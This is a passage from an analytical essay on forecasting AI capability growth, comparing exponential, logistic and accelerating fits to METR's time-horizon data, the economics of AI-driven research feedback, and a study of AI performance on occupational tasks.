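on which each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. With n = 1, that is half as long. With n = 13.5, it is 95% as long, which looks almost like an exponential over ten doublings. A poor fit for n = 1 says little about the milder curves.

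METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit, because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. It would be more accurate to say that the data can't determine where such a curve would level off. If E is the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start and L is its ceiling, then

h = E / (1 + E/L).

A logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential while the horizon h is far below its ceiling L. It falls short of the exponential by the fraction h/L, so a horizon at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential.

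A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling will always fit about as well as an exponential. If a measured horizon of five hours is 10% below the exponential trend, the best estimate of the ceiling is 50 hours. If it is 20% below, the estimate falls to 25 hours, and if it is on or above the trend, there is no sign of a ceiling. METR's January confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it, which is too wide to distinguish between these cases. The record can rule out ceilings that the horizon has already passed, but it provides little information about higher ones.

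*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader version of this objection. METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the estimates. The post instead uses a Bayesian version of the ability-and-difficulty approach behind the ECI and tries four shapes for growth. All four fit the January data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points, which the post treats as a tie. They give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

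The post and METR can both be right, because METR rejected two shapes that miss the middle of the record by a factor of ten or more, while the post compares shapes that all follow the record closely. The post also accepts that METR's method "gets the main story right". So the good fit supports an exponential as a summary of 2019 to 2025 and as a short-range forecast. Beyond a few more doublings, the preference for an exponential has to come from the argument about inputs.

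### What the shorter doubling time shows

METR's change of tasks can't be the main reason for the shorter doubling time, because the doubling time also shortened on the old tasks alone. On those tasks, it was 196 days for the whole period and 109 days since 2024, which is 44% shorter. Changing to the new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2024 by only another 19%.

Within a single collection, too, single steps largely determine the horizons of the oldest models, while tasks of several minutes or hours determine those of recent ones. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where the two collections meet, at about one minute. When they left out the single steps, the horizon grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than the full series had grown since 2019. They still judged that the two trends agreed, so combining the collections is unlikely to explain a halving of the doubling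 time. The uneven difficulty of successive doublings could also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian revised the horizons of GPT-4-era models most, and the recent trend starts with those models, so the size of the speed-up is less certain than METR's chart suggests.

Other measures also suggest a real change. Ho and colleagues date the change in the growth rate of their capability scores to April 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. However, the WeirdML V2 record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short to detect a change reliably.

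It is harder to tell whether the pace changed once, around 2024, or has been rising all along. The table gives average doubling times between a few leading models, based on METR's January time horizons and the original estimate for GPT-2.

| From | To | Growth of the horizon | Months | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 49 | 7.3 months |
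| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 23 | 5.7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 9 | 3.7 months |

The appearance of steady acceleration depends on using the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as a dividing point. The November 2023 version, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, is just as reasonable a choice. Using it in the table instead gives doubling times of 8.4, 3.8 and 3.7 months, which looks like a single change at the end of 2023. The two versions have nearly the same horizon, so a trend line that starts at the later one leaves out eight months without progress. Any trend that starts in 2024 is so steep partly because it begins just after this lull.

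The two accounts produce similar curves. On the bent line, the horizon doubles every 8.4 months until November 2023 and every 3.8 months afterwards. On the accelerating curve, the doubling time starts at about eight months in 2019, and each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. Both pass through the measured horizons of GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The bent line puts the March 2023 GPT-4 at about half its measured horizon, and the accelerating curve puts the November 2023 version at nearly three times its measured horizon. By November 2026, the accelerating curve has a doubling time of 3.6 months, which matches METR's current figure. This match is weak evidence, because anyone can produce it by choosing the rate of acceleration after seeing the data.

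Estimates of the pace also change quickly as new models arrive. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The speed-up was gradual, and the post noted that there had been no very large jumps even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. After a few more months of releases, the doubling time since 2024 on METR's old tasks was 109 days, shorter than the post's figure for either 2024 or 2025.

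The best evidence for continued acceleration is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. Both periods follow early 2024, so a single change of pace at that time can't explain the finding. But the evidence comes from one company, which redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and the measure is a capability index, not the time horizon. The software horizon's doubling time is 3.6 months, close to the earlier 3.7 or 3.8 months instead of half as long, although such a recent change would barely affect a line fitted over several years.

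The two curves will stay close for some time. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the bent line reaches about 430 hours in November 2027 and the accelerating curve about 510. This difference is much smaller than the error in METR's measurements. By November 2028 they reach about 3,800 and 10,700 hours. The accelerating curve becomes infinite in late 2032.

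## The cases for faster and for slower growth as the default

An infinite time horizon means that an AI system succeeds more than half the time on tasks of any length, so a curve that becomes infinite in 2032 makes sense here, though it would be absurd for most quantities. Some forecasters expect AI to reach an infinite horizon and argue that growth must therefore become superexponential. They add that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Others expect the horizon to level off, because nothing grows exponentially forever.

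### The unlimited horizon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) often means an AI system that can do any task a person can do. If no task is too long for such a system, its time horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AGI arrives on any date, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially before then. Kwa calls this a good argument in a research note for METR.

Faster-than-exponential growth also has some intuitive appeal. Someone who can finish a one-hour task may lack the planning skills for a ten-hour task, but someone who can carry a project through for a year probably has nearly all the skills for a ten-year project. Although both steps are tenfold, the second seems to require much less new ability.

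This intuition is more about tasks than about AI. If each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, as in METR's formula, no finite ability gives an infinite horizon. The horizon can become infinite only if difficulty levels off for very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but nobody has the data to show whether the same is true beyond 30 hours.

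The main reply is that whether the curve has to steepen depends partly on how METR defines the horizon. In METR's first collection, people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. If skilled people's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, a system exactly as good as they are has a finite horizon, at the length where they succeed half the time. An ordinary exponential can pass that value. But if METR counted as a success every attempt that went at least as well as a person's, the same system would have an infinite horizon.

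Exponential growth would also be dramatic, even though it wouldn't reach infinity in a finite time. A 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is only 12.3 doublings above 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR's old tasks could measure reliably. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 16 hours to 80,000 in about 44 months.

Even a forecaster who accepts the argument can't get a date from it. In the table, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling is a fixed percentage shorter than the one before.

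| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for the next ten doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 months | never |
| 2% | 33 months | 15 years |
| 5% | 29 months | 6 years |
| 10% | 23 months | 3 years |

The rows differ by only about a year in how long ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) take, but they differ enormously in when the horizon becomes infinite. Kwa reports a similar problem with the AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate programming. Changing one parameter, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on the parameter's value.

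### When AI does the research

The feedback argument, which doesn't depend on how the horizon is defined, starts from the economists' research equation, in which progress depends on research effort and the existing level of technology. If AI systems do part of the research, effort grows as the technology improves, and that leads to further progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which this loop can sustain itself.

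Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let H be the outside inputs to research, such as staff and chips, which grow at the proportional rate n. Suppose that research effort is H·A^s, so that a 1% gain in A lets the same staff and chips do about s% more research. The research equation becomes

dA/dt = θ·(H·A^s)^λ·A^φ = θ·H^λ·A^E, where E = φ + λ·s.

E is the total strength of the feedback. It combines the effect of existing knowledge on new research, φ, with the extra research that AI does. The proportional growth rate of A is

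g = θ·H^λ·A^(E−1).

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how this growth rate changes over time:

(1/g)·dg/dt = λ·n − (1 − E)·g.

If E is below 1, the right side is positive when g is small and negative when g is large, so growth settles at λn/(1 − E), the rate at which the right side is zero. If E is above 1, the right side is always positive and increases with g, so A becomes infinite at a finite date.

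| Strength of feedback | If outside inputs stay constant | If outside inputs grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| E below 1 | Each doubling takes longer than the last | The doubling time settles at a constant value |
| E exactly 1 | The doubling time is constant | The doubling time keeps shrinking, but A stays finite |
| E above 1 | The doubling time shrinks to zero at a finite date | The same happens sooner |

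With constant outside inputs, each doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. That is 19% longer if E is 0.75 and 16% shorter if E is 1.25.

In the earlier example, outside inputs grew by 10% a year and technology eventually by 20%, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. If AI's help raises E from 0.5 to 0.75, growth rises to 40% a year, and the doubling time falls from 3.5 years to 1.7 and stays there. Moderate feedback therefore makes growth faster but still exponential. A falling doubling time doesn't show that E has passed 1, because the doubling time also falls while growth is rising to a new steady rate.

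Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, which requires E to be above 1. Their full model separates the efficiency of algorithms from the capability of the resulting AI systems. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the effects along its links. If 1% more efficiency adds 0.5% to capability, and 1% more capability adds 0.8% to the pace of research, the loop contributes 0.4 to E. A small effect at any link therefore reduces the contribution of the whole loop. In their model, even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

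Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They calculate that each one-point rise in the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much faster engineers say they work, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out. About five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so research productivity would have to double each time the horizon does. At 9% per point, it rises by only about half. The gain per point also seems to have been increasing recently. In a note for METR (2026), two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and list several ways an acceleration could fade, such as a shortage of data or compute, or AI becoming very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. They don't find the evidence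 for any of these overwhelming.

The world economy has been through a long acceleration of this kind. According to Open Philanthropy's report on economic growth, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to output since 10,000 BCE becomes infinite by 2047. The usual explanation is that more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, this feedback ended in the richest countries as people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Income per person in those countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since about 1900. A forecaster in 1880 who extended the acceleration would have been wrong, even though the feedback was real and had lasted for millennia. The report argues that AI systems able to replace workers could restart the feedback.

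### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI already speeds up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, they held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled since October 2025, but that 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

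The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz notes that without unreleased models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

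METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the gain comes mostly from AI making human researchers faster.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The 1.9 figure is backed by a published measure, but the public can't verify the 80% figure. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from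 tasks with clear answers.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If algorithms account for a share a of progress and compute growth doesn't change, algorithmic progress must become 1 + 1/a times as fast for the total to double, or three times as fast if the share is one half. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Algorithmic progress requires both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally and progress is proportional to the square root of each, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Since faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, Cotra's best guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about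 twelve.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to compare with the 15% threshold because the speed-up per ECI point depends on how many points Anthropic's models gained as it built up. If they gained 28 points, which is two years of progress at the recent pace of the best models, the speed-up is under 9% per point. If they gained 15 points, which is two years at roughly the pace before 2024, it is about 17%. Cotra's figure also depends on an assumption about how labour and experiments are related, so it is weak evidence about how strong the loop is.

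Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the link from better AI to more labour, because labour seems to have grown a lot for only two years' worth of progress. The findings slightly support the link from effort to better AI, because factors other than AI made progress somewhat easier in late 2025.

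The link from labour to total effort is the most doubtful, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so Davidson rejects the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up. But compute might still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Historical data don't settle this either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two ways of measuring research compute. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress is now more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

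The acceleration may also be a one-off. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. If so, each company would have sped up once from the same technique, at different times.

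Totals can mislead in the same way. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it, and that kind of acceleration stops once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total.

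METR's view that AI causes most of the current speed-up counts against the one-off explanation, but its reasons for that view are redacted. If the speed-up came from a one-off change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new pace, whereas if the feedback is strong and growing, the pace should keep increasing through 2027.

### S-curves and the inflection point

The general case for slower growth is that every exponential meets a limit. Bacteria multiply until they fill the dish, and an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an older forum essay, lists five possible limits for AI: compute, algorithms, data, the pace of experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It correctly argues that any one limit is enough to end exponential growth, but its claim that the limit lies near the level of human knowledge is much harder to defend.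 Commenters replied that growth could level off far above human ability, and that much better algorithms must be possible because the human brain learns from far less data than AI systems do.

In the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how close the quantity x is to its ceiling L:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/L).

The curve reaches its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper on a chart with a linear scale, when x reaches L/2. By then, the proportional growth rate of x has fallen to half its starting value. Anyone who says that the time horizon has reached its inflection point is therefore predicting that it will at most double from there.

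In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* predicted that growth would level off. The paper fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling would be about four hours. Later in February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even the low end of the confidence interval was above that ceiling.

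Their more interesting model splits capability into two parts:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

The base part comes from larger models and more data, and the reasoning part comes from training models to work through problems at length. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, the base part's inflection falls in November 2024 and the reasoning part's in June 2026. On this account, growth from larger models was already fading when reasoning took over and kept the charted trend straight.

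Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last curve bends, after which the product levels off. A long exponential record could therefore come from a series of separate technologies, each taking over as an earlier one fades. In that case, growth would continue only if researchers kept making breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

The fit is weak evidence for this. The two-part model has a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But it has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues measured the error on the same data they used for fitting. They also calculated the error from the horizons themselves, so the longest horizons dominate it, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

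A third result shows how much the fitting method matters. When Ge and colleagues replaced both S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. With γ₂ close to zero, that version is the same as METR's exponential, so it could have scored about 340. Its poor score must come from the fitting, so it isn't evidence against exponential growth. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair and describe their aim as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile.

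The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until July 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's level, it reaches about seven hours by then, so the two-part model would level off at about 14 hours. Opus 4.6 nearly reached that in February, though with a very wide confidence interval. In November, five months after the predicted inflection, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities as "improving rapidly".

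*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. To take an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a developer's compute and its share grows tenfold a year. After two years it uses all of the compute, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the total. A return to threefold growth a year would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 7.6 months instead of 3.6.

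### Why nobody can date the bend

Forecasters have often wrongly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. Scott Alexander collects examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but in several countries they kept falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth would stall. Alexander's top example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, because the next model released was far above their curve.

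Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often predictions of a slowdown are wrong. One of the essay's examples is the air speed record. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, each of which improved and then reached its limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for the next technology. An engineer could have predicted that limit by understanding ramjets, but not from the chart alone. The chart of AI time horizons doesn't show their upper limit either.

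### A rule for trends nobody understands

Alexander proposes a rule for such cases, which people call Lindy's law. If a trend has already lasted T years, the probability that it lasts at least t more is

P = T/(T + t).

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years and will last R more, the fraction of its life that has passed is T/(T + R), which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. R is greater than t exactly when this fraction is less than T/(T + t), and the probability of that is T/(T + t).

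Alexander illustrates the rule with two geysers. If one last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance that it erupts within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes T seven years.

| Further years | Chance that the trend ends within that time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
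| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 67% |
| 21 | 75% |

According to the essay, the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the rule gives so much probability to very long lifetimes.

The rule's 22% is the chance of any change of shape, whether growth speeds up or slows down, so it is wrong to quote it as the chance of a slowdown.

The result also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. AI capability has been rising since at least 2019, but at the current pace only since about April 2024. The rule gives that pace, which has lasted 2.7 years, a 43% chance of changing within two years. Leading models' training compute has grown at a similar rate since about 2010, and for a 16-year trend the rule gives only an 11% chance. Each starting date is defensible, so the rule is better suited to rough estimates than to exact probabilities.

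The rule's main assumption can also fail badly. The rule would give a healthy one-week-old baby a 50% chance of dying within another week, and a 90-year-old a 50% chance of living to 180. Nobody would use it in either case, because everyone knows roughly how long people live. The rule is only for trends about which the forecaster knows nothing except their age.

AI isn't quite such a trend. Since it has lasted seven years, the rule gives a 41% chance that it lasts another ten. But capital spending can't grow by 70% a year for that long without reaching the size of today's world economy, so the trend would need much faster progress in algorithms or much faster economic growth to continue. Even the median forecast of seven more years would mean 23 doublings at 3.6 months each, turning a 16-hour time horizon into more than 80,000 years of work. The time horizon will probably stop being a meaningful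 measure before then.

### When a mechanism should replace the default

With a default, forecasters can make useful predictions before anyone understands the process well, and anyone who expects a change has to give a reason. Alexander argues that people who say AI will never reach some worrying level should either model the causes of progress or explain why they don't use the default rule. The same standard applies to people who expect acceleration. Open Philanthropy's report describes an "ignorance story" that is fair to both groups. Growth has changed pace several times in history, and until we understand why, we shouldn't rule out another change. The report gives recent steady growth more weight in short-term forecasts and the long historical acceleration more weight in long-term ones.

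A mechanism should replace the default when it ties growth to something measurable and predicts roughly when and by how much growth will change. An epidemic model does this by using the number of people still uninfected. The slowdown in compute comes close, because companies publish their spending plans and the cost of computing is well known, but its effect on algorithms is uncertain.

The argument from reinforcement learning has the right form, but it depends on reinforcement learning's share of compute, which developers keep secret. Feedback from AI research has a measurable threshold, but current estimates fall on both sides of it. Those estimates justify putting much more weight on acceleration than the record alone would, but not yet making it the default. The unlimited-horizon argument should not replace an exponential forecast for the next few years, because it gives no date. Nor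 should an S-curve fitted to the chart, because it doesn't identify a cause for the date it gives.

Even a forecaster who has no idea whether growth will speed up or slow down should allow more room above the exponential than below it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows 100-fold in two years. Over the same two years, the horizon grows 32-fold if the growth rate halves after the first year and 1,000-fold if the rate doubles.

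## What a doubling time is made of

The time horizon measures capability in hours of human work, so its doubling time depends both on how fast AI is improving and on how much harder tasks get as they get longer. If long tasks are only slightly harder than short ones, a small gain in ability is enough to double the horizon. The horizon can therefore double sooner in one task family than in another where AI is improving faster.

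### Slope divided by improvement

Another way to write METR's formula for the probability p of success on a task that takes a human time t is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β · log₂ t.

Here β is the success-length slope and a is the AI system's ability. If t is in minutes, a equals the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. At the time horizon h the log-odds are zero, so log₂ h = a/β. If ability rises by g a year and β stays the same, log₂ h rises by g/β a year. The horizon doubles whenever log₂ h rises by 1, so the doubling time in years is

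T = β / g.

Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by β, the slope. The doubling time T is how long AI systems take to gain β in log-odds, so it halves if the yearly gain doubles or if β halves.

On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put the recent doubling time on these tasks at about four months. That is three doublings a year, so ability was rising by 3 × 0.6, or 1.8 log-odds a year. A year's gain raises a 50% success rate on a task to 86%, whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours. With the same slope, the original seven-month doubling time corresponds to a gain of about 1.0 log-odds a year, and the current 3.6 months to 2.0.

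The formula assumes that β is the same for older and newer models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found, as Nguyen and Fithian did, that a shared slope predicts held-out results better than separate slopes do.

Fitting a separate slope for each model can also give a better model a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on these short tasks had flattened its fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

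When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, as many do, METR has to guess the slope, β, and assumes it is 0.6. METR could compare this method with a fuller one on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The true slope there was much steeper than 0.6, and the assumption made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did.

### A short doubling time with slow improvement

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI on ordinary paid work, found a shorter doubling time than METR's but a much smaller yearly gain. The study started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. It used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all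 the information needed for an answer.

The researchers gave the examples to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and limited each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and some estimates were longer than a week. After strict quality checks, the data contained 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

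Overall, 60% of the answers were good enough to use without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success depended only weakly on task length. Across all 41 models, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length, or by 0.08 per doubling. A tenfold increase would lower a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

Mertens and colleagues measured progress using only the leading models of each period. For these models, the log-odds of success fell by 0.308 with each tenfold increase in task length, which is a slope of 0.093 per doubling. At a given length, the log-odds rose by 0.41 a year. Dividing the slope by this yearly gain gives a doubling time of 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. The table compares this with METR's software tasks at a four-month doubling time. Its last three rows are calculated from the slope and the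 yearly gain.

| | METR's software tasks | Text-based job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling of length (β) | 0.6 | 0.093 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds (g) | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Doubling time (β/g) | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Success after a year on a task that starts at 60% | 90% | 69% |
| Time for the failure rate to fall from 40% to 20% | 6.5 months | 2.4 years |
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 5 | about 30,000 |

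AI's time horizon is doubling faster on the job tasks than on METR's tasks, but its success rate on the job tasks is rising less than a quarter as fast in log-odds. If the job tasks had METR's slope of 0.6, the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the horizon only every 17 or 18 months.

The last row shows why a horizon means little when the slope is this flat. With the study's estimates, the formula gives the best models of August 2025 a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work, but an 80% horizon of less than three minutes. The 50% horizon is far longer than nearly all the tasks in the study, and it is extremely sensitive to error. If the true success rate were 52.5% where the researchers measured 50%, the horizon would be about twice as long. On METR's tasks, the same error would change the horizon by 12%.

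Mertens and colleagues themselves warn that an almost flat curve that moves up very slightly would have an extremely short doubling time with "virtually no additional automation". They therefore prefer to report progress as the change in success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, success went from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

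Their forecast for 2030 shows the same contrast. If the trend continues from August 2025 to the start of 2030, the horizon would double almost 20 times, growing nearly a million-fold, while success on a 90-minute task would rise from about 70% to 93%. Success rates in 2030 would range from 88% to 97%, depending on task length. They consider these rates an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

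The study's title refers to the shape of the curve. With a steep slope, AI progress is like a crashing wave, because AI starts succeeding at tasks of one length while still failing at slightly longer ones. With a flat slope, it is like a rising tide, because success rates rise together on tasks of all lengths. But how suddenly AI masters a particular task depends on the yearly gain in log-odds, not on the slope. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a gain of 4.4 log-odds, which takes about two and a half years at METR's rate and nearly eleven at the rate for job tasks.

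### Is the slope really so flat?

Errors in the time estimates would make the slope look flatter than it is. If some "ten-hour" tasks really take one hour and some "one-hour" tasks take ten, the two groups will have similar success rates. Such errors also shorten the measured doubling time, because they reduce β more than g. Mertens and colleagues tested the effect on the slope by adding random errors to task times. They started from a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, which they got by fitting one curve to all models in METR's data. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5, whereas METR's own analysis implies that its experts' estimates are typically wrong by a factor of only about two.

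They also removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, since their own study has no tasks that take only seconds. The slope hardly changed, from 1.08 to 0.99. Their preferred explanation is that the work is different, because METR's tasks have definite right answers, such as finding a particular bug, while many of the job tasks have no single correct result.

The study's format may also have flattened the slope. Much of the difficulty of a 40-hour project lies in finding the relevant information, opening files, talking to colleagues and keeping track of earlier decisions. An example that fits into 150 words and needs an answer of at most 700 words leaves most of this out, so a "40-hour" task in the study may be much less demanding than a real one. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had to exclude such work, although the raters confirmed that the remaining examples were realistic.

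Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. The second changes more gradually, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that a moderate change in ability or length doesn't affect the result. This variety flattens the slope and reduces the yearly gain by about the same factor, so it has little effect on the doubling time. Disagreement between raters works the same way. Part of the gap between 0.41 and 1.8 may therefore come from subjective ratings and the great variety of the job tasks, rather than from slower progress in the underlying abilities.

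### Slopes in different occupations

The slope varies a lot between the study's groups of occupations. In half of the 22 groups, success clearly falls as tasks get longer, while in the others the slope is too close to zero to tell whether it does. Newer models improved by roughly similar amounts in most groups. The table shows what the doubling times would be if the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year in every group.

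| Occupations | Success rate, all models | Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 66% | 0.39 | 3.4 months |
| Architecture and engineering | 55% | 0.34 | 3.0 months |
| Computing and mathematics | 56% | 0.29 | 2.5 months |
| Business and finance | 56% | 0.18 | 1.6 months |
| Office and administrative support | 64% | 0.14 | 1.2 months |
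| Legal | 50% | −0.07 (not clearly different from zero) | none |

Every difference in the last column comes from the slope, so these differences don't mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at engineering. The slopes are also imprecise. For office work, the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.28, so the implied doubling time could be from about a day to two and a half months. In the legal data, longer tasks were no harder than short ones, so there is no length at which success falls to 50%.

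The doubling time also depends on the standard of quality. When only answers better than an average worker's count as successes, the slope for all models falls from 0.27 to 0.21, and the doubling time for the leading models falls from 2.7 months to 1.6. The flatter slope alone would shorten it to about 2.1 months. Yet the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve at this higher standard, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the lower one, partly because it starts higher.

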